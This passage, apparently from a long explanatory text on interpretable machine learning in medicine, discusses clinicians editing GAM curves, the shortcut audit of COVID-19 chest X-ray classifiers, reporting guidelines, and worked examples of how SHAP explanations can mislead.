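The doctors quickly understood how the model worked but had trouble judging whether a curve was medically right. They normally weigh many measurements together and follow them over the whole course of an illness, but each graph isolated one number from the last hours or days before discharge. Doctors know what a high lactate means, but few have an intuition for the interquartile range of carbon dioxide over 24 hours. Hegselmann and colleagues suggest that clinicians should choose the inputs before training, so that they judge only quantities they use.

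Two habits the team noticed in itself are more worrying. The members tended to come up with explanations for curves without clear evidence. They also tended to trust the model more when they understood a curve less, assuming the algorithm had found something useful. Both habits make the doctors more likely to keep a curve, and they are strongest when the doctors have the least knowledge to judge it.

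An earlier experiment at the same hospital measured how far doctors agree when they judge alone. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, showed twelve doctors eight components of a model that predicted death in hospital. Four doctors had a scientific background, four were specialists and four were still in training. None had experience with the method, so they learned it from a ten-minute video. Four components covered a single variable and four covered a pair of variables. The researchers chose four components that followed medical knowledge and four that contradicted it.

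The doctors read values off the graphs correctly 91 per cent of the time. They were right 83 per cent of the time when judging statements about the graphs, such as whether a breathing rate of 35 carried a lower risk than a rate of 30. Guessing would have given 50 per cent. They typically said they were certain they had understood.

The doctors then decided whether to include each component in the model, and they hardly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when all raters agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce, was 0.01 (confidence interval −0.07 to 0.10). The researchers had expected low agreement. Some doctors included most components and meant to treat the model's output with caution, while others accepted only curves that matched what they already knew. The doctors did not see the error bars or histograms that the later team used, and they had no agreed list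 of problems, so a better procedure might produce more agreement. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that doctors in general would have chosen the same 18 removals as the team in Münster.

### GAM Changer: editing a curve instead of deleting it

The Münster team could only keep a component or remove it. GAM Changer, the editing program Wang and colleagues used to repair the pneumonia model, allows smaller changes. A user can select part of a curve and drag it up or down, level it, join its ends with a straight line, or make it rise or fall steadily. The program immediately recalculates the model's accuracy for all patients or only for those the edit affects.

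Its most detailed clinical example is a model that predicts whether a child in hospital will receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A physician on the research team had trained it on the records of 26,564 children and edited it while three colleagues watched on a video call. The temperature curve had a dip between 103 and 104°F (about 39.4 to 40°C), where a higher fever lowered the predicted risk. The group suspected doctors were waiting to see whether medicine would bring the fever down, and so started sepsis treatment too late for the model to count it. The physician levelled the dip and smoothed several small ones at higher temperatures. "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer," said the physician, who worried that a child could die because their temperature fell in a dip.

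The group edited the curve for breathing rate more cautiously. Above the normal rate for the child's age, the predicted risk moved up and down. A straight line would have removed these fluctuations, but also a plateau between 8 and 28 breaths above normal. The physician attributed the plateau to children with asthma or bronchiolitis, a common chest infection, who breathe fast but rarely need treatment for sepsis. An editor without that clinical knowledge could easily have drawn the straight line. The group instead chose a tool that makes the smallest changes needed to stop the curve from falling, which preserved the plateau.

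Other edits depended on which kind of error the physician considered safer. The model predicted a lower risk for children whose blood pressure was far below normal. Only 19 of the 5,000 children loaded into the program had readings more than 20 points below normal, and most of those readings were probably errors. The physician raised their predicted risk anyway, because a false alarm about sepsis is safer than a missed case. Wang and colleagues say they would edit a model for prostate cancer screening in the other direction, since false alarms do more harm there.

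These examples show that physicians can use the program, but they are not a trial of it. Both physicians belonged to the research team. Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital and follow its performance there, which they considered the proper test of an edit.

Their formal user study involved seven data scientists and a model of loan repayment. The participants rated the program an average of 6.14 out of 7 for ease of use, and all seven gave it the top score for enjoyment. They disagreed about what to edit. The model gave applicants with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying, and five participants found this plausible because these applicants may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five removed the pattern anyway. One expected other inputs to capture inexperience, and the other did not want to penalize applicants for having no debt.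 Another participant refused to change the pattern without asking a finance expert.

### Deleting a true pattern

The loan example illustrates the main objection to letting experts edit a model, which is that they can delete a real pattern. They may do so knowingly, for a reason such as fairness, or because they don't recognise it. The second case is more dangerous in medicine, since one purpose of fitting a model to thousands of patients is to find relationships that no doctor has noticed.

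The Münster review was exposed to this danger because "cannot be interpreted" was its most common reason for removing a component, and doctors may be unable to interpret a curve that is accurate. One of the removed curves described the trend in a patient's white blood cells over three days. A different readable model, from Leiden University Medical Center, uses separate rules to sort intensive care patients into five risk groups. According to Leiden Bio Science Park's *LUMC develops explainable AI to help decide when ICU patients are ready to leave*, one group that stood out was patients whose white cell count rises sharply in the last 24 hours. The two models use different periods and different patients, and the Münster curve may have had a shape that made no medical sense. But a trend in white cells could plausibly be a real warning sign, and the team had only about three minutes to consider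 the curve.

As with the asthma edit, test scores do little to distinguish a good deletion from a bad one, since either can lower them. Even a deletion that leaves the score unchanged may matter. Wang and colleagues found that changing a small part of one curve barely affects overall accuracy, so a few patients could lose a justified warning without a visible change in the score.

One can reasonably defend the Münster team's decision to remove components that doctors didn't understand. Doctors cannot check such components, and if removing them barely reduces accuracy, the hospital gives up little to get a model its staff can vouch for. This argument is convincing for the five pairs, which made the model worse on the test patients. It is less convincing for single curves that doctors merely found unfamiliar, and it would fail for a model whose accuracy depended on such curves.

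A safer procedure would be to investigate an unfamiliar curve before deciding whether to delete it. The team's explanation of the clotting curves is a good example, because it points to a change in the hospital's measuring procedure that other people can verify. Lengerich and colleagues did something similar when they compared dips in risk curves with treatment records. Reviewers could also write down their decisions separately before discussing them, which would at least reveal the curves where the decision depends on who reviews them.

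Data from a second hospital can also help. A pattern that appears in both places is unlikely to come from chance or from one laboratory's procedure, although it may still come from treatment both hospitals give. Hegselmann and colleagues had the Boston records for such a comparison, but built the Boston model only from inputs the doctors had kept, so it cannot show whether any of the deleted curves would have reappeared.

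## Chest X-ray models for COVID-19 that recognised the source of the image

The doctors in Münster could judge their model one curve at a time because each input was a named measurement. A neural network that classifies X-rays takes thousands of pixels as input instead. In 2020, researchers published many such networks for detecting COVID-19, often with accuracies above 90 per cent. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt several of them and found that most of the networks' performance came from shortcuts, many of which were clues to which collection an image came from.

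### Positive and negative films from different places

Laboratory tests for the virus were scarce in early 2020 and missed many cases, so diagnosis from an ordinary chest film was attractive. Developers had few films of patients with COVID-19. They took positive films from a public collection on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data, where images from journal articles and other web pages had been gathered. They then added negative films from older and much larger collections. Ozturk, Talo and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Detection of COVID-19 Cases Using Deep Neural Networks with X-ray Images*, used 125 positive films from GitHub and 1,000 films from an American collection, half labelled as pneumonia and half as having no findings. Their network, DarkCovidNet, distinguished COVID-19 films from those without findings with 98.08 per cent accuracy.

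In such data, anything that reveals where a film came from also reveals its label. Suppose the American hospital marks its films with an "L" in a typeface that no other hospital uses. A network that detects only that letter will classify every film correctly, including those held back for testing. DeGrave, whose dissertation reprints the study in full, calls this worst-case confounding. One popular group of corrections trains a network to ignore an image's source. This cannot work here, because a network that ignored the source would also have to ignore the label.

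The team deliberately reproduced the flaw in its Dataset I. The negatives were the films of ChestX-ray14, the large collection from the chest drain case, and the positives came from a collection of 408 films on GitHub. In the text, DeGrave treats all 408 as positive, although his table lists only 312 as COVID-19 and most of the others as different kinds of pneumonia. Even if the other 96 are counted as negative, a program that used only the source collection of each film would have an AUC above 0.999.

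### Ten architectures tested on the other dataset

The team trained ten architectures, or network layouts, in case the fault lay in one design. They included the network from *COVID-Net* (Wang, Lin and Wong, 2020), DarkCovidNet, several general-purpose image networks and a logistic regression fitted to image features. The main results come from DenseNet-121, a general-purpose network common in X-ray research. Training has a random element, so the same instructions can produce different models. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*, the team eventually built and audited hundreds of models.

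The team also needed films from elsewhere. Dataset II came from the region around Valencia in Spain, with 96,270 negative films from one hospital and 1,596 positive films from several. The team expected it to contain fewer shortcuts, because both halves came from one region and one research group had published them. It then tested each model on held-back films from its own dataset and on films from the other. For DenseNet-121, the AUCs were as follows:

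| Training data | AUC on its own held-back films | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I (ChestX-ray14 and GitHub) | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II (Valencia region) | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The models lost about half of their margin over guessing. Their AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76, or from 0.49 to 0.26 above the 0.5 that guessing gives. The Allen School (2021), the computer science school at the University of Washington where the team worked, reported this as accuracy falling by half. The Spanish dataset did no better than the patchwork from GitHub, probably because its two halves also came from different hospitals and different periods.

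None of the ten architectures exceeded 0.80 on the other dataset, and the worst result was 0.49, no better than guessing. The simpler models also had gaps, so it is unlikely that the networks failed only because they were too flexible.

A drop like this can occur even if the model uses no shortcut. Films chosen for journal articles probably show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some of the positive patients may have had clear lungs. To test whether this explained the drop, the team relabelled the Spanish films, counting them as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. A model trained with the new labels scored 0.973 on its own dataset and 0.74 on Dataset I, so most of the gap remained.

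### How the team computed its saliency maps

The fall in AUC pointed to shortcuts without identifying them. To find them, the team first made saliency maps with a method called Expected Gradients, which explains a film by comparing it with other films. The method gives pixel i of film x this score:

φᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Here f is the model's output, x′ is a comparison film from the COVID-negative training images, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The program blends the two films in the proportion α and measures the slope at pixel i, which is how fast the model's output changes as that pixel gets brighter. It multiplies the slope by the difference in the pixel's brightness between the two films, then averages the results over many comparison films and values of α.

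Suppose a pixel's brightness is 0.9 in the patient's film and 0.2 in the comparison film, and the slope is 2 throughout. The pixel's score is 0.7 × 2, or 1.4. A pixel with the same brightness in both films scores zero, however steep the slope. The map colours pixels by rank, so some region always stands out, even when no part of the film matters much.

Other researchers had questioned saliency maps because, in medical models, the maps often fail to mark the disease. DeGrave points out that the maps may be accurate and the models may be ignoring the disease. The team tested its own maps on 100 films that the model had classified as negative. It replaced the 10% of pixels with the highest scores with the corresponding pixels from an average positive film. This changed the model's output more than replacing the same number of random pixels did. The test supports the claim that the highlighted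 pixels matter to the model, but a person still has to work out what they show.

Some maps highlighted the lungs, as a radiologist would hope. Many also highlighted the laterality marker, the letter that identifies the patient's left or right side. On films from GitHub, they highlighted arrows that authors had drawn for readers. For one positive film, the map was brightest in the bottom corners, and for another it highlighted only the diaphragm, the muscle below the lungs. Radiologists do not routinely look for COVID-19 in the diaphragm, the edges of the film or the outline of the heart, but these areas vary with how the patient stood and whether the X-rays passed through the body from front to back or back to front.

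The direction of the X-ray beam illustrates how a shortcut can fail in a new place. In Dataset II, which is Spanish, the beam had passed from front to back in 58 per cent of films from the COVID-positive collection and 5 per cent of the COVID-negative films. In Dataset I, the figures were 26 and 40 per cent, so a model that had learned from Dataset II to associate front-to-back films with COVID-19 would be misled.

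### Turning positive films into negative ones

A saliency map shows which parts of an image a model is sensitive to, but not how those parts would have to change to alter its prediction. The team therefore trained a CycleGAN, which uses one generator network to make COVID-negative films look positive and another to do the reverse. They trained two other networks, called discriminators, to distinguish the converted films from real ones, and trained the generators to produce films that the discriminators would classify as real.

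Training also penalised the generators if a film that passed through both of them came out different from the original. This encouraged each generator to change only what distinguished the two groups and to preserve the rest of the patient's anatomy. The auditor could then compare the original and converted films side by side.

The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, which is a real sign of COVID-19. They also added and removed laterality markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The team had trained the generators without using the COVID-19 models, so these changes were evidence only about the data. To test whether the models used the same features, the team gave them the converted images. The AUC fell from about 0.99 to 0.14 for one dataset and 0.11 for the other. Scores that far below 0.5 mean that the models usually gave the opposite answer after conversion, so the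 generators had changed most of the features the models used. Because the generators changed the lungs and the markers together, the result could not show which had mattered.

### Swapping markers and shoulders

The team separated the features by editing films by hand. It swapped the laterality markers, which are letters near the edge of the image, between one positive and one negative film and left the lungs untouched. On the negative film, the model's log-odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which raised the predicted probability from about one in a million to about one in two. On the positive film, the log-odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which still corresponds to a probability of nearly 99 per cent.

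Pasting in any patch might change a network's score, so the team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive film's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative film's score as much. These counts follow from the published p-values, which equal (r + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of random swaps and r is the number with a larger effect.

The position of the shoulders was a less obvious possible cue. They tended to reach the top edge of the image in positive films and to sit slightly lower in negative ones. When the team copied the shoulders of a negative film into its top corners, the model's log-odds for COVID-19 rose from −11.24 to −4.77. The saliency map highlighted the shoulders only after this edit.

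Because two or three striking films could be exceptions, the team repeated the marker swap on 20 randomly chosen films from Dataset II and the shoulder test on 20. In every film, the edit changed the output more than random patches did on average. This is the strongest evidence in the audit, because the team changed one feature at a time and compared the effect with a control.

To remove the markers, the team cropped every film to its central 75 per cent, which cut off most of the text, and trained the models again. The retrained models performed no better on the other dataset. DeGrave suggests that the films contained many redundant shortcuts, so a model without markers could use the position of the shoulder blades or the size of the heart. This is a conjecture, but it fits the swapping results better than the idea that markers never mattered. Something similar happens when an editor removes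 asthma from the pneumonia data and related inputs take its place.

### Positives and negatives from the same hospitals

The first version of the study, a preprint (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020), had only these two datasets. The published study adds Dataset III, which keeps the Spanish positives but replaces the negatives with 3,086 films that the same hospitals took over the same period. Dataset III has about one-twentieth as many films as Dataset II.

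A model trained on Dataset III had an AUC of 0.79 on its own held-back films and 0.80 on Dataset I, so the gap between internal and external results had nearly disappeared. Its AUC on Dataset I was also significantly higher than the 0.70 of the model trained on the much larger Dataset II. Anyone who compared the two models only on their own held-back films would have chosen the Dataset II model, which scored 0.995 against 0.79, even though it did worse on Dataset I.

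The team also compared the two models' saliency maps on 21 randomly chosen films and judged that the new model relied less on shortcuts in 19 of them. In the other two, its maps highlighted a gas bubble in the stomach and a medical device more strongly than the old model's did. The researchers made these judgements themselves, knowing which model had produced each map, so the count is weaker evidence than the AUCs.

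### What a test at another hospital can miss

The shortcuts were detectable because the markers and beam direction differed between the two original datasets. A shortcut that works in both places, as the chest drain does, would go unnoticed, and DeGrave and colleagues found possible examples in the COVID-19 data. In both datasets, patient position differed between positive and negative films in a similar way, even apart from beam direction, and men were more common among the positives.

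To find out whether a network could use such features, the team retrained the same network to predict the patient's sex and the direction of the beam. It predicted both with AUCs of about 0.95 or higher, even on films from the other dataset. The information was therefore easy to learn, but this doesn't show that the COVID-19 models used it. Sex can't have contributed much by itself. In each dataset, the share of women was about eight percentage points lower in the positive collection than in the negative one, so a model that used only the patient's sex would have an AUC of about 0.54. The patient's position may have helped more, but nobody measured by how much.

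DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of disease. They measured a loss of about half of that performance on X-rays from outside sources, and judged that some of the remainder probably relied on shortcuts common to both datasets. Their warning that an external test alone can miss a shortcut doesn't depend on the exact share.

Persistent shortcuts are undesirable even while they work, because they may stop working at a third hospital and may add nothing to what the doctor already knows. If a doctor has already considered the patient's sex, a model adds no new evidence by inferring it from the X-ray, and the doctor may count the same information twice.

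DeGrave and colleagues therefore want developers to use explanation methods as well as external tests before a model reaches patients. But they note that sex and beam direction affect the whole film, so the maps show them less clearly than a letter in the corner. Both checks could miss a shortcut that is common to all hospitals and spread over the whole image.

### One to three maps per paper

Several of the criticised papers had included their own explanations. *COVID-Net* describes an audit with a method called GSInquire, intended to show that the network did not rely on irrelevant parts of the image, and warns of models that make the right decision for the wrong reason. It shows three X-rays and reports no shortcuts. DeGrave counts four other groups with similarly confounded data that published one to three maps each and also found no problem.

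The same architecture had a large gap between internal and external results in DeGrave's tests, so he suspects that the original network also used shortcuts. He cannot say why its audit missed them. Auditing more films might have revealed them, or GSInquire may be unable to detect them. GSInquire's developers had not put the code in a public repository for others to check.

People can miss a shortcut simply because they look at too few maps. Suppose, for illustration, that the shortcut is visible in the maps of 30 per cent of films. Three randomly chosen films will all look fine about one time in three, while a hundred will almost certainly include some that do not. A miss is even more likely if the developers choose clear examples for print. Janizek told the Allen School that a model may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that the problems become clear only after looking at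 many, so the team recommends examining a sample large enough to represent the whole dataset. The team sorted 100 random films from each dataset by hand to see how often the maps highlighted laterality markers, and found this kind of work laborious.

DeGrave also faults these papers for not involving medical experts who could interpret the maps. This criticism is too sweeping, since the DarkCovidNet paper's first author worked in a hospital radiology department. DeGrave's own audit didn't use a panel of radiologists either. He and his co-first author, Janizek, were training as doctors while studying for doctorates in computer science. They relied on published descriptions of COVID-19 in chest films and thank a physician, David Janizek, for advice on how the disease looks.

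This was probably enough for the faults they found. Anyone can see that a letter on an X-ray is not a symptom, and a medical student can look up whether radiologists examine the diaphragm for COVID-19. It would not have been enough to judge whether a model was reading a faint shadow in the lung correctly. The same laboratory later relied on dermatologists for that sort of question when it audited skin cancer models.

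The models probably did little harm. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use was likely rare or nonexistent, because doctors usually relied on laboratory tests. Several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it on patients or only for research. In his dissertation, he adds that the team later found reports of similar systems in clinical testing or full use.

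### Shortcuts inside the lungs

Later research has found shortcuts that a saliency map would be unlikely to expose. Some developers had tried to remove markers and borders by training models only on the lung area of each film. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) explain in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that this does not solve the problem, because hospitals' machines and software produce images with different contrast and sharpness. These differences also appear within the lungs, so a map that highlights the lungs would reassure a radiologist even if the model had relied only on differences between machines.

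Zhang and colleagues therefore examined the data before training any COVID-19 model. They randomly split 46,894 normal chest X-rays into two halves and altered the contrast of one half. Since none of the patients was ill, a network that learned to tell the halves apart could only be using contrast. They trained other networks in the same way to detect sharpness.

They then tested these detectors on COVID-19 films from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group whose positives and negatives came from the same hospitals and period. The AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56, close to chance, as expected if the two groups do not differ in contrast or sharpness. When the researchers deliberately introduced a difference, the detectors separated the groups perfectly. This check makes their later findings more convincing than an unexplained heatmap would be.

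On COVIDx, the public dataset from the COVID-Net project, the detectors separated positive from negative X-rays with AUCs of 0.81 for contrast and 0.84 for sharpness, although they had not been trained to recognise COVID-19. On three datasets assembled by medical professionals, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. One of the three was a version of the Spanish collection behind Dataset III, which supports the team's choice of that collection as a cleaner source.

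Zhang and colleagues also trained COVID-19 models on COVIDx and on the Henry Ford films. The COVIDx model had an AUC of 1.00 on its own test films and between 0.57 and 0.61 on the three outside datasets. The Henry Ford model scored 0.78 on its own films and between 0.75 and 0.79 elsewhere. It performed about as well as the model trained on Dataset III, although its films came from another country. Both studies suggest that a realistic score for this task was nearer 0.8 than 0.99. The detectors find only the differences they were trained to find, and Zhang and colleagues did not develop a way to remove the shortcuts.

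Other researchers have tried to automate the inspection of the films. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of clinically viable imaging models that a review found a year into the pandemic, and says that more data do not necessarily help. Its software, AutoQC, checks large collections and selects a subset of films for a person to review, which would reduce the labour that DeGrave and colleagues complained about.

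More recent networks still carry information that could serve as a shortcut. In 2026, Cajas and colleagues applied their 13 detection methods to the embeddings of seven image networks on one collection of chest films and of four on another. On the first collection, between six and eight of the methods detected the patient's sex in the embeddings. But three of the 13 also gave a positive result on every artificial dataset that contained no shortcut. Without those three, the count was between three and five out of ten, and on the second collection it was two or three. The methods also gave identical results for age and race within each network, which Cajas and colleagues attribute to the methods' yes-or-no thresholds rather than to the patients. Even a reliable positive result would show only that the information is available to a model. Testing whether the model's diagnoses depend on that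 information requires an experiment on its predictions, such as swapping the markers between two films.

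## Why medical papers are expected to explain their models

Several of the papers on COVID-19 networks printed one to three saliency maps, none of which exposed a fault. Such maps are now so common in papers on medical models that a newcomer could think they are required for publication. One checklist that tells authors what to report does require something similar, but a later and broader one does not. Custom seems to explain more of the practice than any written rule.

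### What the checklists demand

Groups of researchers write reporting guidelines, which list what authors should disclose so that readers can judge a study. Authors do not have to follow a guideline until a journal's editors adopt it. *Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies* (2025) lists eight guidelines and appraisal tools for medical machine learning from 2020 alone, including MI-CLAIM, CLAIM and CONSORT-AI.

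MI-CLAIM (minimum information about clinical artificial intelligence modeling) requires every manuscript to include at least two techniques for examining the model. For a model that uses measurements such as blood tests, authors would often report the weight of each input and a sensitivity analysis. Here a sensitivity analysis means describing the five cases in which the model was most confident and right, the five in which it was most confident and wrong, and the five in which it was least confident. For images, saliency maps replace the weights.

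Authors must also discuss what the results mean given the model's performance, and how reliable the model would be if the data changed. They therefore have to provide an explanation, not just state whether they made one. But they choose the techniques, and the form has a column for notes on items they have not completed. An editor who checked only that the form was included could accept a paper whose authors had not examined the model.

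CLAIM, a checklist for studies of medical images, has an item on explainability methods, but authors can publish without meeting it. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis* (2026), a review of models that detect disease around dental implants, scored each paper on 40 CLAIM items. The papers met between 67.5 and 82.5 per cent of the items, but only one paper reported an explainability method. *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours* (2025) scored 325 studies, which on average earned 19.8 of the 38 points for methods. The journals evidently did not require every item, although some of these papers may be older than CLAIM.

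CONSORT-AI applies to reports of clinical trials that test an intervention with an AI component. It does not apply to papers that only develop a model from past records, as most of the papers in the earlier cases did. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* (2026) warns authors against treating these lists as interchangeable.

TRIPOD+AI is the broadest of the four and covers studies that develop or test a prediction model by regression or machine learning. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out 27 items with 52 sub-items, none of which calls for an explanation of the model. The closest is item 22, under which developers give details of the full model, such as its formula or code, so that others can run it on new patients and evaluate it.

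The group took candidate items from MI-CLAIM, CLAIM and CONSORT-AI, among other sources, so its members knew of the earlier demand. It sought feedback on its list in two surveys, the first with 170 respondents and the second with 200. The members included Oakden-Rayner, Ghassemi and Beam, who had argued that current explanations rarely tell us much about an individual decision. Collins and colleagues state that the guideline covers reporting and does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model, which alone may be reason enough to leave out a demand for a particular kind of analysis.

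Other guidelines vary just as much. In *Consolidated Reporting Guidelines for Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Modeling Studies*, Klement and El Emam (2023) merged 17 guidelines they rated as high quality into a list of 37 items in five categories, one of which is explainability. The median guideline contained 75 per cent of the items on describing the data but only 33 per cent of those on explainability.

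There is little evidence on what reviewers and editors do with such lists. Klement and El Emam cite a study in which papers that reviewers rated as following the guidelines tended to receive more favourable editorial decisions, and an inconclusive evaluation of reviewers' use of guidelines. Both concern reporting guidelines in general, so neither shows that a missing explanation leads to rejection. Legal duties of transparency are separate because they apply to those who supply or use a system. According to Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, the EU's AI Act requires providers to disclose a system's use, purpose and limitations.

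### SHAP in 63 of 76 papers

In *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research*, Caterson, Lewin and Williamson (2024) looked for papers on health records that used post hoc explanation methods that work with any type of model. They found 76, published between February 2017 and June 2023, and 63 (83 per cent) used SHAP. An earlier review that they cite covered 2009 to 2019 and found only five papers that used such methods.

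The reviewers excluded papers without such explanations, so the 83 per cent is SHAP's share among papers that explained their models. It does not measure how many medical papers do so. One rough comparison suggests that many do not. Collins and colleagues cite at least 731 studies of COVID-19 prediction models from the first year of the pandemic, while Caterson and colleagues found ten COVID-19 papers that met their criteria. Many of the 731 may have used images or simple regression, which would have ruled them out. Even so, it seems very unlikely that journals rejected every model submitted without a SHAP plot.

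Grote (2023) remarks in *The Allure of Simplicity* that almost all papers on images have used saliency maps at some point. This is an impression rather than a count, and the papers on dental implants are an exception.

Caterson and colleagues also found that authors rarely evaluated their explanations critically. Authors seldom said why they had chosen SHAP. Only one of the papers that used SHAP or LIME, which fits a simple model around one patient, reported the settings its authors had picked. Some authors ranked the inputs both by SHAP and by how much the model's error grew when they shuffled each input. The two rankings often differed, and the authors rarely commented on the differences.

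A few papers explained a black box by training a simpler model to imitate it, but only one team measured how closely the imitation matched. Its simpler models accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in one black box's predictions and 57 per cent in another's, so the explanations missed much of what the black boxes did. Another team imitated a random forest for dementia with a single decision tree. It then used this approximation to make a claim about patients, reporting that a person who could not identify three animals in a cognitive test had a 95 per cent chance of developing dementia.

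### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP adapts a rule from economics for dividing a profit among the people who jointly earned it. The inputs take the place of the people, and the profit is the gap between one patient's prediction and the average prediction. In an example from Padmanabhan and colleagues, the average risk is 10 per cent and the patient's risk is 15 per cent. SHAP might credit 2 points to age, 4 to blood pressure and −1 to current medication, which add up to the gap of 5. The SHAP value of input i is:

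φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty group. The size of the group is |S|, and v(S) is the model's average prediction when the inputs in S have the patient's values and the others vary. The second bracket is the change in that average when input i joins the group. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the group S would have joined before i if the inputs joined one at a time in random order. With two inputs, each weight is one half.

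Suppose a model predicts death from a severe infection and takes two yes-or-no inputs. One is a high level of lactate in the blood, a sign that the body is short of oxygen. The other is whether a doctor ordered a repeat of the lactate test. In this invented example, 45 of 100 patients have both, 45 have neither, 5 have only the high lactate and 5 have only the repeat order. The model uses only the repeat order, giving a risk of 30 per cent to patients who have one and 10 per cent to everyone else. It works because doctors repeat the test on patients who worry them, so the order is a shortcut, much like the chest drain.

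The average prediction is 20 per cent. For a patient with both a high lactate and a repeat order, the prediction is 30 per cent, so SHAP divides the 10 extra percentage points between the two inputs. It does this by fixing one input and varying the other, and the split depends on whether it draws the varying values from all patients or only from patients who share the fixed value.

| Inputs fixed at the patient's values | Average prediction, drawing from all patients | Average prediction, drawing from similar patients |
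|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| High lactate | 20% | 28% |
| Repeat order | 30% | 30% |
| Both | 30% | 30% |
| **Credit to lactate** | 0 points | 4 points |
| **Credit to repeat order** | 10 points | 6 points |

The 28 per cent is an average: 45 of the 50 patients with a high lactate also have a repeat order, and 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 = 28. In the last column, the credit for lactate is therefore ½ × (28 − 20) + ½ × (30 − 30), or 4 points, and the credit for the repeat order is ½ × (30 − 20) + ½ × (30 − 28), or 6 points.

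Drawing from all patients gives the lactate no credit, which is correct in that changing it would never change the prediction. But the program then also evaluates the model on combinations that seldom occur, where a more complicated model might behave arbitrarily. Drawing from similar patients avoids this, but gives the lactate 4 of the 10 points even though the model doesn't use it. A clinician seeing that plot could reasonably conclude that the model was using a sign of illness. At a hospital that repeats the test on everyone, the same model would put every patient at 30 per cent.

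A second model could use only the lactate and still agree with the first model on 90 of the 100 patients. If the program draws from all patients, the 10 points would now go to the lactate instead of the order. Only the model has changed, not the patients or their disease. A SHAP plot therefore describes what a model depends on, but it cannot show which input matters biologically. Padmanabhan and colleagues similarly warn that a high SHAP value could come from a proxy for something unmeasured.

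### A ranking that hides the direction

Many of the papers that Caterson and colleagues reviewed include a bar chart that ranks the inputs by the average size of their SHAP values over all patients, ignoring their signs. Without the signs, the chart can hide the kind of fault that the pneumonia project found.

The asthma term in the pneumonia model was about −0.22 on the log-odds scale. If one patient in ten has asthma and SHAP uses all patients as its baseline, the SHAP value for asthma is −0.198 for each patient who has it and +0.022 for everyone else, with an average size of about 0.04. If the model had instead learned that asthma raises the log-odds by 0.22, the signs would switch but the average size would be the same, so a chart of average sizes would show an equally long bar for asthma. A doctor who knows that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia would be reassured to see it on the chart,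 even though the model had learned that asthma lowers the risk.

Another common plot avoids this problem. It has a dot for every patient, placed by SHAP value and coloured by whether the input is high or low, so a reader can see that asthma lowers the predicted risk. But the reader still has to check the direction of each input, and a misleading direction is obvious only for inputs whose effect doctors already know.

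A sensible ranking of inputs is also weak evidence that the model predicts well. Padmanabhan and colleagues used 1,189 records from a heart disease dataset to illustrate the methods, and because the example was only for teaching, they did not hold back any patients for testing. Two different models both gave high importance to chest pain and to a feature of the heart tracing that cardiologists use. Padmanabhan and colleagues caution that this agreement does not show how either model would perform on new patients. A reader who recognised the top few inputs in a research paper might not think to check that performance.

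### Reasons for wanting an explanation

Caterson and colleagues give trust as one reason for explaining a model, because hospitals may leave a useful model unused if patients and doctors do not trust it. But a misleading plot can persuade people as well as an accurate one can, so trust by itself does not justify requiring authors to include a plot.

Error detection is a better reason. MI-CLAIM's drafters wanted a check that a model's accuracy came from relevant inputs and not from artefacts in the data. *Evaluating Explainability* (2026) argues that explainable systems are easier to debug, monitor and audit. The pneumonia and X-ray cases support this. Less convincingly, MI-CLAIM's drafters add that examining a model with excellent performance is more relevant than examining a weaker one. This makes sense if the aim is to learn about the disease, since a model that predicts badly reveals little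 about it. It is poor advice for finding shortcuts, because the X-ray networks got their excellent scores by using shortcuts.

Another common reason to explain a model is that the explanation could reveal a pattern no doctor has noticed. Caterson and colleagues found that most of the 76 papers stressed the value of explanations for reasoning about causes, especially for COVID-19, which doctors then knew little about. A SHAP plot can suggest a hypothesis to test, but it cannot support a causal conclusion. On the pneumonia data, for example, it would have suggested that asthma protects people.

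Peer review is probably another reason, though it seldom appears in print. Medical journals send papers to clinicians for review, and a cardiologist who may be unable to judge how a neural network was tuned can still judge whether age and chest pain belong at the top of a list of the model's most important inputs. Authors who expect reviewers to ask for an explanation have a reason to include one in advance. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* now offers authors and reviewers 14 items for evaluating explanations.

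### Whether accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should not require every model to be explainable. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. On his view, careful testing justifies the use of a treatment, and a good theory of how it works is often unavailable. A persuasive theory can even lead to harm. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue made cancer less likely to return, until trials refuted the idea.

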